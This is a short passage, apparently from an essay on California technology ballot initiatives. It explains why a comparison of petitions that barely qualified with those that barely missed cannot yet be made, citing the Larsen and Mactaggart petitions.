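A better test would compare campaigns that barely collected enough signatures with campaigns that barely missed, since the two groups would probably have similar causes and funding. That comparison isn't possible yet for California technology law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that technology questions rarely went to the ballot until recently, and the two petitions in the table, Larsen's and Mactaggart's, each had at least 60% more signatures than required.
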